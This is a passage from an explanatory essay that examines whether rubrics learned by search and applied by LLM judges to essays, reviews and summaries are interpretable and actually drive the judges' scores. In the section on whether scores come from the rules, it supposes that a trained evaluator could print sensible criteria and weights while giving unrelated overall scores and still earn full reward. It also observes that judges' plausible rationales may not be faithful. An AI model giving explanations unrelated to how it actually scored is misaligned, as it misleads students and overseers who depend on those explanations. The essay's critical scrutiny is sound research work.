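# Are Distilled Scoring Rules Interpretable, and Do They Match Human Reasoning?

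## What distilled scoring rules are and what is claimed for them

A distilled scoring rule is a written set of grading criteria, with guidelines for awarding points on each. A computer search selects the rule because scores produced with it come close to the scores people gave. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, then uses the rule to grade new texts, such as school essays or summaries. Developers commonly describe these rules as aligned with human judgement and interpretable, meaning that a person can read them and see how the grading works. Distilled scoring rules are unrelated to the "proper scoring rules" of forecasting, which are formulas that reward forecasters for reporting honest probabilities.

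An LLM evaluator, or judge, is an LLM that scores a text or chooses the better of two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt for scoring a single text. It tells the model to act as an expert evaluator, consider helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and reason step by step before giving a whole number from 1 to 10. The prompt does not define the difference between a 6 and a 7, so the model has to use its own standard. Comparing two answers avoids part of this problem, but *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that educational feedback and rubric-based grading need calibrated absolute scores.

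Schools have long used rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for LLMs as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. It distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which consist only of yes-or-no checks. Most distilled scoring rules for essays and summaries are analytic.

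Writing rubrics by hand is laborious, and *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that rubrics from off-the-shelf LLMs match human-written ones poorly. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) found that LLMs' evaluative language is consistent within a model but differs across models, so the scoring standard would depend partly on which model writes the rubric. According to *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (2026), most existing human rubrics are written for human raters, and adapting them to LLMs takes manual work that does not scale.

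Learning the rubric from data is attractive because large collections of human scores already exist, and a rule that reproduced them might capture the raters' standard without anyone having to spell it out. The optimized rubric-writing instructions in *Learnable Assessment Skills* often led to better scoring than expert rubrics did. *HypoEval* (2026) needs only 30 human evaluations. Other methods, including Auto-Rubric and Inverse Constitutional AI, learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes Inverse Constitutional AI as compressing this preference data into a constitution.

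### Searching for a rule

Meng and Mao published a complete method of this kind in December 2025. They objected that human-designed evaluation principles are expensive and often fit neither the annotated data nor the way LLMs understand them.

In Meng and Mao's method, a rule is a set of sub-rules, each consisting of a criterion and a guideline for scoring it. One sub-rule they learned for school essays has the criterion Organization, and its guideline is only twelve words long, not counting the scores. Paraphrased, it gives a 5 or 6 to essays with a logical structure and "smooth transitions", a 3 or 4 to essays that have only a basic structure and move unevenly from one point to the next, and a 1 or 2 to essays that have no real structure and are confusing to follow.

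An LLM writes the candidate criteria when prompted for a set number of "assessment dimensions" that are not already on a list, are objectively measurable, and are as independent of each other as possible. Each comes with a guideline of at most 60 words that covers the whole scale. For essays, Meng and Mao put six known criteria in the prompt and let the model add others, which gave a pool of ten, from ideas and content to audience awareness.

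The search then assembles rules from the pool. One kind of move adds a sub-rule. Another has the LLM rewrite the guidelines to be either much stricter or much more lenient, so that the same text would get a lower or higher score. (The printed prompt for the stricter version also includes the line that the same text should get a higher score, apparently left over from the lenient one.) If each of the ten essay criteria has an initial, a stricter and a more lenient version, and a rule can have up to six sub-rules, there are about 235,000 possible rules. Testing them all on even a few hundred essays would be far too expensive.

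Meng and Mao use Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. The partly built rules form a tree, in which each move leads from one rule to a slightly different one. In each cycle, the program follows promising branches to a rule it has not yet expanded, makes a new move there, tests the resulting rule, and records the outcome back up the branch to guide later cycles.

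To test a candidate rule, the program has the LLM score sample texts on each sub-rule. It averages the sub-rule scores with equal weights, so an essay with 5 for organization, 4 for word choice and 3 for evidence gets a 4 overall. The rule's reward is a measure of how well these predicted scores agree with the human scores across the sample. Meng and Mao used 200 samples for this stage. When they computed the reward from pairs of texts instead of the whole sample, the best rules had much less in common with one another.

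Choosing which branch to follow involves a trade-off. A branch with a high average reward deserves more attention, but a branch with few visits may simply have been unlucky so far. The usual formula for balancing the two is UCT (upper confidence bound applied to trees). Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *RuAG*, who ran a very similar search for logical if-then rules, write it in a form equivalent to:

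UCT = average reward of the branch + C × √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the number of visits to the parent, n is the number of visits to the branch, and C is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose that after ten visits to the parent, the branch that adds Organization has eight visits and an average reward of 0.60, and the branch that adds Word Choice has two visits and an average reward of 0.50. With C at 0.5, the values are about 0.98 for Organization and 1.26 for Word Choice, so the search tries Word Choice again. With C at 0.1, they are about 0.68 and 0.65, so it chooses Organization.

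The prompt that Meng and Mao print for proposing sub-rules contains no scored texts. The LLM draws the criteria and wording from its general knowledge and from any criteria the researchers listed. The search uses the human scores only to decide which proposals to keep. Among the high-value sub-rules, Organization appears only in its initial version, so the data seem to have selected that guideline without changing its wording. Evidence and Support appears in all three versions (initial, stricter and more lenient).

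### Two ways to use the rule

One way to use the rule, which Meng and Mao call Chain-of-Rule, requires no training. The rule goes into the judge's prompt, and the judge writes a brief analysis and a score for each criterion before giving a "comprehensive score". The printed prompt does not tell the judge to use the equal-weight average that the search used, so the final score can differ from the average of the criterion scores.

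Chain-of-Rule changed the grading. On essays, a judge without the rule gave mostly 2s and 3s, although 4 was a more common human score. With the rule in the prompt, the scores moved closer to the human distribution but clustered between 3 and 4.

The other use is to train a model, called RuAE (rule-augmented evaluator), by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. The prompt gives the model two texts and a list of candidate sub-rules. The model selects which criteria to treat as important, assigns them weights, analyzes both texts and gives each an overall score. The reward has two parts, one for the scores themselves and one for ranking the texts correctly.

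Training helped most on long texts that call for specialist judgement. Meng and Mao report that RuAE's agreement with human essay scores was 20.3% higher than that of DeepSeek-R1, the runner-up and the largest model in their comparison. On Amazon reviews, RuAE did not outperform QwQ, another reasoning model. They also tried fine-tuning a model directly on high-reward reasoning from the search, and this variant's performance fell the most. They attribute this partly to training samples that could contain wrong scores on particular criteria even where the overall score was right. This matters because the reward in the search also depends only on the overall score.

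### The four datasets

Meng and Mao tested the method on four collections of human scores, and the search started from different material in each.

| Dataset | What the human scores measure | Criteria in the prompt at the start | Most sub-rules in a rule | Reward measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | Quality of school essays, 1 to 6 | Six known essay criteria | 6 | Quadratic weighted kappa |
| Relish | Relevance of scientific literature, 0 to 2 | Scientific elements such as goal and method | 4 | Mean average precision |
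| Amazon | Star rating that goes with a product review, 1 to 5 | None | 3 | Mean squared error |
| SummEval | Quality of machine-written summaries, averaged over four aspects | The same four aspects | 4 | Correlation |

(Mean average precision rewards a ranking that puts the relevant papers near the top. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predicted and human scores.)

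The Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) collection matters most for the comparison with human criteria. It holds nearly 13,000 essays on eight assignments, or prompts, and two raters scored each essay. Meng and Mao took more than 3,500 essays from two of the prompts, a letter to a local newspaper about the effects of computers on people and an argument about censorship in libraries. Mathias and Bhattacharyya explain in *ASAP++* that the original data contain only overall scores for these prompts, so they had other annotators score five attributes: content, organization, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions (spelling, punctuation and the like). Meng and Mao cite the ASAP++ guidelines for their human criteria but list six, the sixth being evidence and support.

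The other three collections involve different kinds of judgement. More than 1,500 scientists contributed to Relish, a biomedical collection. SummEval has 100 source texts with 16 summaries each, and its human score is an average of ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In the Amazon data, the person who wrote the review also gave the stars, which grade the product. A rule that predicts the stars from the review's tone therefore measures the customer's opinion of the product rather than the quality of the text.

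### Measuring agreement

Claims about distilled rules lean on a handful of statistics. Some compare scores and others compare lists of criteria.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the standard measure in essay scoring. It gives partial credit for near misses and then corrects for chance. If a scale has n points and two graders give the scores i and j, the credit is 1 − ((i − j)/(n − 1))². On a six-point scale a difference of one point still earns 0.96, and a difference of five points earns nothing. Kappa is then

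(observed credit − chance credit) / (1 − chance credit)

where chance credit is what the graders would earn if each kept the same mix of scores but paired them with texts at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that gives every essay the most common score gets 0, however often it happens to be right.

Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena give a small example in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*. One rater scores three essays 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 2, 1 and 3. The observed credit averages 0.83, the chance credit is 0.67, and QWK is 0.50. If both raters give the last essay a 4 instead of a 3, they still disagree by one point on the same two essays, but QWK rises to 0.78 because the scores spread over a wider range.

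The effect also appears with real essays. On the ASAP prompt about computers, Doewes and colleagues trained ridge regression models to predict either the mean or the sum of the two raters' scores. QWK was 0.66 for the mean and 0.74 for the sum, so only the sum passed 0.70, a common threshold for accepting an automated scorer. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, by Albatarni and Elsayed, likewise reports that QWK gives unstable or misleading results under certain conditions of dataset size, class imbalance and score range. A search that ranks rules by their QWK on 200 essays may be vulnerable to some of these problems.

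Correlation (Pearson's r) measures how well two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. R-squared (R²) measures how much better the predictions are than simply guessing the human average every time: it equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the human scores. Suppose people give four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The judge is exactly one point too harsh each time. Correlation ignores that and comes out at a perfect 1. R² drops to 0.20, since the mean squared error is 1 and the variance 1.25. QWK lands in between, at 0.71, as the formula in RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics* makes easy to check:

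QWK = 2 × covariance / (variance of human scores + variance of judge's scores + squared difference of the means) = 2.5 / 3.5

(In an ordinary linear regression R² equals the squared correlation, which would be 1 here, so it pays to check which version a paper reports.)

Human scores contain errors, which limit how high all these numbers can go. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, simulated pairs of raters on a scale from 0 to 10. When rating errors were large (a standard deviation of 3 points), the two raters agreed at a QWK of only 0.48. A model that predicted every essay's true score exactly would still have reached only 0.80 against the raters' average. A QWK of 0.80 is therefore nearly the best possible result on some datasets but a poor one on others.

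The measures for comparing lists of criteria are simpler. Suppose a distilled rule has four criteria, a human rubric has five, and three appear in both. Precision is the share of the rule's criteria that are also in the rubric, here 3/4. Recall is the share of the rubric's criteria that are also in the rule, here 3/5. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared criteria divided by the number of distinct criteria across both lists, here 3/6, or 0.50.

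Jaccard similarity can also compare rules with one another. The ten best rules from Meng and Mao's standard search had an average similarity of 0.47, against 0.13 when the reward came from pairs of texts. They also ran the LLM's proposal step 15 times, at a setting that increases randomness, and most similarities between the resulting sets were between 0.3 and 0.4. Meng and Mao call this high and note that different wordings can carry the same meaning. The numbers alone are less impressive, since two lists of equal length with a Jaccard similarity of one third share half their items.

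### Five claims in one

Meng and Mao conclude that their approach "produces human-aligned evaluation rules". They base this on an analysis of whether the search yields "interpretable and practical scoring rules". They inspect the Relish and Amazon criteria, finding that the Relish criteria fit the priorities of biomedicine and the Amazon criteria fit common expectations, and they test the essay criteria for overlap with a human list. Their vocabulary is typical of the field. The HypoEval paper calls its evaluator reliable and interpretable, and Zhang and colleagues describe their logical rules as understandable to both humans and LLMs.

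These words bundle together at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. People can understand the rule. A demanding version of this is simulatability, which means that a person who has the rule can predict or reproduce the score. Zhang and colleagues' example of a logical rule, that a temperature of at least 30 degrees and humidity of at most 50 percent mean a sunny day, passes easily. It is less obvious that two readers would agree on what counts as "smooth transitions".
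2. The scores come from the rule. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the score, and merely plausible if it seems reasonable to people. An LLM can write a paragraph about organization and arrive at its number some other way.
3. The rule predicts human scores. This is score agreement, and it should hold on texts that played no part in the search.
4. The rule names the criteria people use. The usual evidence is criterion overlap with a human rubric, a set of criteria and guidelines that people wrote.
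5. The rule gives the reasons annotators had. Here the comparison is with rationales, the reasons people state for particular judgements, and the result is rationale agreement. Overall scores like those in ASAP cannot supply it, because they come without reasons. Meng and Mao themselves allow that on many tasks people do not follow one unified set of rules, and that their method may then fail.

A readable rule can closely match raters' scores without capturing their reasons, as a made-up case shows. Suppose the raters of some essays favored long ones because long essays tended to offer more evidence. A search returns a rule whose only criterion is Organization, and the judge applying it gives longer essays higher organization scores whatever their structure. A teacher would understand the rule, its scores would agree well with the raters', and Organization would be on the school's own rubric.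 But length would be driving the scores, and the rule would not mention evidence, the raters' actual reason. A rule about evidence might have fit the same scores just as well. High score agreement alone cannot rule out this situation, called underdetermination, in which several different rules fit the data about equally well.

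## Whether people can understand and apply the rules

Researchers call a scoring rule "interpretable" when people can read it, when they can apply it and reach the same scores as the judge, or when it helps them notice that the judge has scored something badly. Anyone can read the twelve-word Organization guideline that Meng and Mao's search selected, but it is less clear that a teacher grading essays could use it in the other two ways.

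In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many papers call models interpretable without defining the word, and wrote that such claims may have a "quasi-scientific character". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined and uses Lipton's terms to sort models.

One of those terms is simulatability. In Lipton's strict version, a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. A model written as rules may not meet this standard, since a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Meng and Mao make their rules easier to follow by limiting the number of sub-rules and the length of each guideline, much as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its decision trees.

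Even so, a distilled scoring rule meets the strict standard only in its last step. A person can average a 5, a 4 and a 3, but those numbers come from an LLM with billions of parameters, whose calculations nobody can work through by hand. A person can instead read the essay, apply the guideline using their own judgement and see if they reach the same number as the LLM. Whether they do depends on the rule's wording as well as its length.

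Lipton also describes a weaker property, decomposability, which requires each part of a model to have an intuitive explanation. His example is a decision tree with a branch for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Sub-rules resemble such branches because each has a name and a description, but nobody can measure "smooth transitions" the way they can measure blood pressure.

A rule must also help someone do a task. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide who needed treatment would have been dangerous. A doctor who saw "asthma lowers the risk" in a written rule could have objected. Similarly, a teacher who reads the rule next to an essay's score could realize that the score is wrong.

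### Three levels of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, hold that an evaluation should match the contribution that researchers claim. They distinguish three levels:

- In an application-grounded test, people do the real task. Teachers might review a judge's grades, some with the distilled rule and some without, while the researchers count how many wrong grades each group catches.
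- In a human-grounded test, people do a simpler task. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) gives the difficulty of recruiting the target users as the main motive for this level.
- In a functionally grounded test, a formal measure, such as the number of sub-rules, stands in for people.

*Explain To Decide* (2023) lists three formats for human-grounded evaluation. In a forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they predict the output for a new input, such as whether the judge will give an essay a 3 or a 4. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what would have to change to get a different output, such as which paragraph a student should fix to turn the 3 into a 4.

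Printing the rules and judging them sensible does not reach any of these levels. Meng and Mao cap the length and number of rules, which would support a functionally grounded argument that the rules are simple. But they report no test in which anyone else read the rules or graded with them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) found that application-grounded tests were rare in research on language models and similar systems, because they take a lot of time and have to be designed for each application.

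A forward-simulation test would take fewer resources. According to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), there is no set protocol for measuring simulatability. Its survey used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted correct answers. An earlier study cited in the paper measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's actual output.

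Either measure could work for scoring rules if the test includes a control group that predicts the judge's scores without seeing the rule. People already have an idea of what a good essay looks like, so they would guess many of the scores without any rule. If people without the rule miss the judge's score by 0.8 points on average, and people with it miss by 0.7, the rule has improved their predictions by 0.1 points, however readable they found it.

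### The published rules, line by line

Meng and Mao print some of the rules with the highest average rewards for each of their four datasets, so readers can check the wording.

The Amazon rule is the easiest to understand and probably the least informative. Its Satisfaction Level sub-rule gives a 5 to reviewers who express complete satisfaction and would highly recommend the product, a 3 to neutral reviewers, and a 1 to completely dissatisfied ones. Its Positive Sentiment sub-rule runs from overwhelmingly positive reviews to overwhelmingly negative ones. Customers use star ratings to report their satisfaction, so predicting the ratings from expressed satisfaction is nearly circular. Both the people given this rule and the control group would predict the scores well.

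The two sub-rules are also hard to tell apart. A score of 2 for Positive Sentiment requires "significant dissatisfaction", and a score of 2 for Satisfaction Level requires dissatisfaction with several aspects of the product. Averaging the two scores mostly counts the same impression twice.

Some of the learned rule's wording came from the prompt, not the search. Meng and Mao's prompt for generating sub-rules includes an example guideline about sentiment, and the learned rule's description of a 2 repeats a sentence from that example word for word. A reader could easily mistake the sentence for a discovery about Amazon customers.

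The rule made little difference to some judges. The smallest model that Meng and Mao tested, Qwen-2.5-7B, was off by an average of 1.20 stars with the rule and 1.21 without it. DeepSeek's error fell from 1.18 to 0.21 with the rule, but it also fell to 0.31 when the model instead wrote its own criteria before scoring.

The essay guidelines have a different problem, which is that each description covers two points on the six-point scale without distinguishing between them. If a reader places an essay in the same bands as the judge, such as 5–6 for organization, 3–4 for word choice, 3–4 for evidence and 1–2 for ideas, the average could be anywhere from 3 (from 5, 3, 3 and 1) to 4 (from 6, 4, 4 and 2). The range is one point for any combination of bands, because each band spans one point. With the rule in its prompt, the judge scored most essays between 3 and 4, so even a reader who always chose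 the same bands as the judge would often be unable to tell which of the two scores an essay would get.

Some neighboring bands overlap as well. For Evidence and Support, the lowest band covers "minimal to some evidence" and a basic understanding, while the middle band covers "limited to some relevant evidence" and a basic grasp of the topic. An essay with some evidence and a basic grasp could fit either band, unless the reader can tell whether the evidence is relevant or only "loosely related". For Ideas and Content, the lowest and middle bands both include an inconsistent writer's voice. The middle band also includes writing that "may lack focus", which could describe any essay, focused or not.

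The middle band for Word Choice is "adequate, generic language". A teacher could underline generic phrases, but "adequate" is itself a grade, so the teacher has to decide what is good enough before applying the guideline. "Precise", in the top band, is easier to apply because a teacher can point to an imprecise word. But it is paired with "vivid", and the guideline leaves open how to score an essay that is precise and dull.

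The criteria overlap too. Ideas and Content covers supporting details, which also belong under Evidence and Support.

Under most of the rule for Relish, the collection of scientific papers, two papers get a 2 if their applications, domains, goals or findings are closely related, a 1 if they are somewhat related and a 0 if they are unrelated. A reader does learn from this to compare the papers' applications rather than, say, their methods. But findings earn a 2 if they share a theme or "contribute to a broad understanding", and it is hard to think of two biomedical papers whose findings would not qualify.

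The SummEval rule for summaries contains the clearest guideline, for consistency, and one of the most confused, for relevance. The consistency scale runs from major factual errors to perfect alignment with the source, which a reader can check sentence by sentence. A summary scores 1 for relevance if it lacks key information, but the other four levels describe how much irrelevant material it contains. A short summary that omits the main point but contains nothing irrelevant therefore fits the description of a 1 and at least part of the description of a 5.

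The labels "stricter" and "more lenient" also need care. The prompt for the stricter version contradicted itself about which way scores should move, so readers can't tell from the label which half of the instruction the LLM followed. Ideas and Content appears among the high-value sub-rules only as a lenient version, and its text fits that label because an essay can reach the top band with writing that is merely clear.

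Evidence and Support is harder to classify. All three versions are among the high-value sub-rules, but Meng and Mao print only one, without its label. Its top band requires only "sufficient and relevant evidence", which seems lenient, but its bottom band includes essays with some evidence, which seems strict. Scoring the same essays with each version would show how strict each one is. The mix-up did not necessarily harm the search, which rewards whatever fits the human scores, but anyone who uses the labels to infer how strict raters were about evidence could get it backwards.

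### Why general rules are easy to agree with

Readers will probably agree with these guidelines, since good essays do have sufficient and relevant evidence. But their agreement tests a description only against the texts it is supposed to fit.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 essays received a high score, and that the phrase "shows some understanding of the topic" fits 36 of them and 54 of the other 60. A reader who has good essays in mind will agree with the phrase, but only 36 of the 90 essays it fits have high scores. That is 40%, the same share as among all 100 essays. A narrower phrase, such as "answers an objection that a reader might raise", may fit only 30 of the high-scoring essays and 6 of the others. Some readers will object to it because it leaves out more of the good essays, but 30 of the 36 essays it fits, or 83%, have high scores.

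People also agree with rules that use evaluative words like "adequate" because each reader decides what the words mean. A strict teacher and a lenient one can both accept that adequate language deserves a middle score, then disagree about whether the language in many essays is adequate.

An LLM can still write vague guidelines when asked to be specific. Meng and Mao's prompt called for guidelines that were clear, specific and highly instructive, but the model still used the word "adequate".

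### What a usable rule would need

The faults in the printed rules suggest four requirements. A rule should not define a score by something that is nearly the score itself. Readers should be able to tell adjacent levels apart. Each criterion should cover something the others do not. Finally, it should be possible to show that a rule is wrong by finding a text that meets its description of a high score but received a low one.

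Similar standards already exist for rubrics that people write. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people write and revise with rubrics, and the tool includes a rubric for judging rubrics. Distinct levels count for 40% of the score, and language that describes observable evidence counts for 30%. The other 30% is for criteria that measure what matters and don't overlap, so each piece of evidence belongs under only one. The rubric has no explicit check for circularity. A teacher writing a rubric is unlikely to need one, but a search that rewards anything that predicts the score can easily produce a circular rule.

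A rule that could be wrong is also easier to contest. Writing about proposals for a legal right to an explanation, Lipton argued that useful explanations would have to rest on falsifiable propositions and give people a way to contest them. A student can do little to dispute a score based on "uneven transitions". If the guideline instead gave a 3 or 4 to essays in which at least two paragraphs could be swapped without anyone noticing, the student could dispute the score by showing that no two paragraphs in the essay were interchangeable. This guideline might measure organization less well, but a teacher could find that out by trying it.

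Judging rules by their wording alone may be a mistake, because people manage to grade with human rubrics that are full of vague words. The rubric in Bai and colleagues' writing experiment, the ESL Composition Profile, describes middling vocabulary as an "adequate range" and middling organization as "somewhat choppy". Two experienced tutors still agreed closely when they used four of its criteria to grade the same 24 essays. Their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was between 0.80 and 0.87 for the separate criteria and 0.96 for the total.

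So a rule that looks vague may still work for people who share enough background. It is unclear how much the wording contributed, because the tutors came from the same university tutoring center, had five and eight years of experience with rubric-based grading, and did not grade a comparison set without the rubric. The estimates are also rough because there were so few essays. The 95% confidence interval for content runs from 0.55 to 0.95.

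The differences between criteria fit the idea that describing observable features helps raters agree. Agreement was highest for language use, where the rubric lists errors such as tense, number and word order, and lowest for content, where it uses phrases like "limited knowledge" and "some knowledge" of the subject. An LLM judge also agreed with the tutors most on language use (a QWK of 0.73) and least on content (0.53).

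### Tests with people

People who understand a model well enough to predict its output may still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which about 3,800 participants saw a model's estimates of apartment prices in New York. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw how it combined them. Those who saw how the two-feature model worked were the best at predicting its estimates. But seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

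That casts doubt on the assumption that a teacher with a distilled rule will check the judge better. But a scoring rule differs from a price formula, and it could make the teacher's checking better or worse. A teacher who reads that an essay has a "logical structure" might examine the structure more carefully, or might see a logical structure because they expect one.

Other experiments have tested whether people can find the meaning that researchers see in a model's output. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang and colleagues (2009) studied topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. They showed people five words from one group and one intruder, and asked which did not belong. In a meaningful group the intruder is obvious, like "apple" in a list of animals. People often found the intruder less easily in groups from models that were better at predicting new text, so a model's predictive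 success was a poor guide to whether people could understand its groups.

The same test would suit scoring rules. A researcher could show teachers five essays that the judge rated 5 for organization and one that it rated 2, and ask them to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed one time in six. If the teachers did no better than guessing, the result would show that the judge's "organization" is not what they mean by the word, even if they had approved of the guideline.

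Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, ran a human test on something closer to a distilled rule. They studied reward models, which score LLM answers in a way that matches people's choices between them. Each of their models contains several small scorers, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert counts for a given prompt. In the sparse version, the router usually gives most of the weight to a single expert. To find out what an expert specialized in, they had an LLM summarize the 20 prompts for which it received the most weight. One summary was "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem".

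Five annotators with at least a master's degree in computer science or linguistics then looked at five randomly chosen experts from each model. They first saw ten of an expert's top prompts and rated from 1 to 5 how coherent the prompts were as a group. Then they saw the LLM's description and rated how well it captured the pattern. The sparse model received the highest average ratings on both questions, but only its advantage in coherence was statistically significant. Agreement among the annotators was only fair to moderate.

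With so few annotators and experts, the second result may mean only that the study was too small to detect a difference. Still, people can see a pattern in a set of examples more clearly without getting a noticeably better sentence to describe it. That matters here because a distilled rule consists of sentences.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions predicted the experts' weights. A second LLM decided which of 200 prompts matched a description, and they correlated its answers with the weight the expert had received. The average correlation for the sparse model was 0.38. For one expert, whose description was about technical advice and problem-solving in software engineering and IT, it was −0.19. That description is easy to read, but a person who used it to predict the expert's weight would have done worse than someone who ignored it.

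Bai and colleagues come closest to testing whether people can understand and apply the rules on a real task, although their participants used rubrics that people had written or were writing themselves. In the main experiment, 48 university students and graduates revised short essays with help from an LLM. A third saw only an overall score and a general comment. Another third also saw a rubric with a score for each criterion. The rest used the full iRULER tool, which let them click on a rubric level to see why their essay had or had not reached it, and ask for a revision that would reach it.

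| Help with the essays | Average gain, rubric-based LLM judge | Average gain, general LLM judge | Helpfulness rating (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and comment | 16.2 | 16.1 | 1.5 |
| Read-only rubric | 23.8 | 19.2 | 1.7 |
| iRULER | 30.8 | 26.7 | 2.3 |

(Gains are in points out of 100.)

The full tool beat the general comment on every measure in the table. Its lead over the read-only rubric was significant for the general judge's scores and for helpfulness, but not for the rubric-based judge's scores. Some people got little help from reading the criteria alone. One participant with the read-only rubric hardly used it because it offered only "very general things", and a participant with the full tool was frustrated by the rubric until she tried the suggested revisions.

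A second experiment, in which 36 people designed rubrics from scratch, supports the point more strongly. The read-only rubric, which scored participants' drafts without explaining the scores, received a helpfulness rating of 1.1, compared with 1.7 for the general comment and 2.3 for the full tool.

These results cannot show that explanations alone made the difference, because the full tool also rewrote people's work for them. Most of the outcomes are also LLM scores, although the rubric-based judge's total scores agreed well with the two tutors' on a sample of 96 essays (a QWK of 0.88). Bai and colleagues suggest that their tool helps people anticipate how a draft will fare, but they didn't ask anyone to predict a score or spot a wrong one. They measured writing quality, which people can improve by accepting good suggestions.

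Their smallest study may be the most useful for anyone who wants to check a distilled rule. Six people wrote their own rubrics, used them to grade a text, and revised them about twice on average. One realized only after applying the rubric that the Organization criterion also measured grammar, and decided to narrow it to structure. Another said that grading with a rubric immediately after writing it "helps me spot flaws in my rubric right away".

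## Whether the scores come from the rules

When a judge gives an essay a 4 and writes that the structure is basic and the transitions are uneven, readers may find the explanation plausible. It is faithful only if those flaws helped produce the 4. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction in a 2020 paper on explaining language models, and argued that people's approval of an explanation is evidence only of its plausibility.

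According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), the outputs of LLM judges often look coherent and plausible even when they are wrong. Reading more of a judge's explanations therefore does little to show whether its scores come from the rule. A better test is to change the rule or the text and see whether the score changes as it should under the rule.

### The same rule in different models

Zhang and colleagues' rule about sunny days gives the same answer on any computer because it tests whether the temperature is at least 30 degrees. A guideline about "smooth transitions" needs a model to apply it to an essay, and models differ in what they count as smooth. The reward such a guideline receives in a search therefore depends on both its wording and the model applying it. Meng and Mao used DeepSeek-V2.5 throughout their search to write the sub-rules, rewrite them and score the sample texts.

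They then put the rules into the prompts of three models, and the benefit varied widely. On essays, agreement with human scores (QWK) rose by 0.21 for DeepSeek-V2.5 but by only 0.03 for each of two Qwen models. Meng and Mao expected some of this, warning that an LLM can deviate from even a well-crafted rule when it writes a rationale or assigns a score. They add that the problem may be worse if one LLM distills the rule and another applies it. Tests on a benchmark called RubricBench found that LLM judges also misapply correct human rubrics.

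Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured how the choice of model affects judgments on a simpler task. Ten reasoning models judged whether the answers in 600 question-answer pairs were accurate. Switching models changed leniency, roughly how readily a judge accepts an answer, by up to 56.1 percentage points. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 points. The judges' accuracy rarely changed much, so a researcher who checked only accuracy could have missed both effects.

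Judges with similar average scores can also decide differently about individual texts. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which borrows methods from the refereeing of wargames, two judge models ruled on the same 378 submissions under two methods that set how far a judge could depart from the rules. The two models used that freedom very differently. The model and the method had little effect on the average ruling, but they did affect which submissions succeeded. Differences in model and method left most of the variation in the rulings unexplained.

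### The procedure searched and the procedure used

During Meng and Mao's search, the judge scores an essay on each sub-rule in a separate request, and the program averages the scores. The averaging step is faithful by construction, since anyone can check it. The separate requests also keep the score on one sub-rule from influencing the score on the next.

Chain-of-Rule has neither advantage. The judge works through all the criteria in a single response and then chooses an overall score, which need not be the average. The judge therefore uses the rules in a different procedure from the one the search selected them for.

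Chain-of-Rule also draws its rule at random from the five with the highest average rewards. Suppose one rule covers organization and word choice, and another covers evidence and ideas. If an essay deserves a 5 for organization, a 5 for word choice, a 3 for evidence and a 2 for ideas, a judge that applied both rules perfectly would give it a 5 under the first rule and a 2.5 under the second. The real gap is usually smaller, because the top rules share many of their criteria. Still, a student who asks why an essay got its score needs to know which rule was in the prompt. The published accuracy figures are also for a mixture of rules.

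RuAE, the trained evaluator, chooses and weights the criteria anew for each pair of texts, so the rule can change from pair to pair. An essay with a 5 for organization and a 2 for evidence would get a 4.4 if organization had 80% of the weight, and a 2.6 if evidence did. A student's score could depend on which other essay the program paired with theirs.

Nothing in RuAE's training checks that it uses the weights it prints. The reward depends only on how close the two overall scores are to the human scores and whether they put the texts in the right order. Meng and Mao describe the training as a way to make both the rationale and the score consistent with people and with the rules, but a response could list sensible criteria and weights, give overall scores unrelated to them, and still earn the full reward. Recalculating the overall scores from the printed weights and criterion scores would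 expose such cases, but Meng and Mao do not report doing this.

Their main comparison also leaves open whether the scores come from the rules. In the chain-of-thought baseline, the judge writes its own scoring guidelines before it scores a text. Meng and Mao gave this baseline the same criteria, such as organization and coherence, that they supplied to the search.

| Task and judge | No criteria | Judge writes its own guidelines | Learned rule |
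|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Essays, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Essays, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
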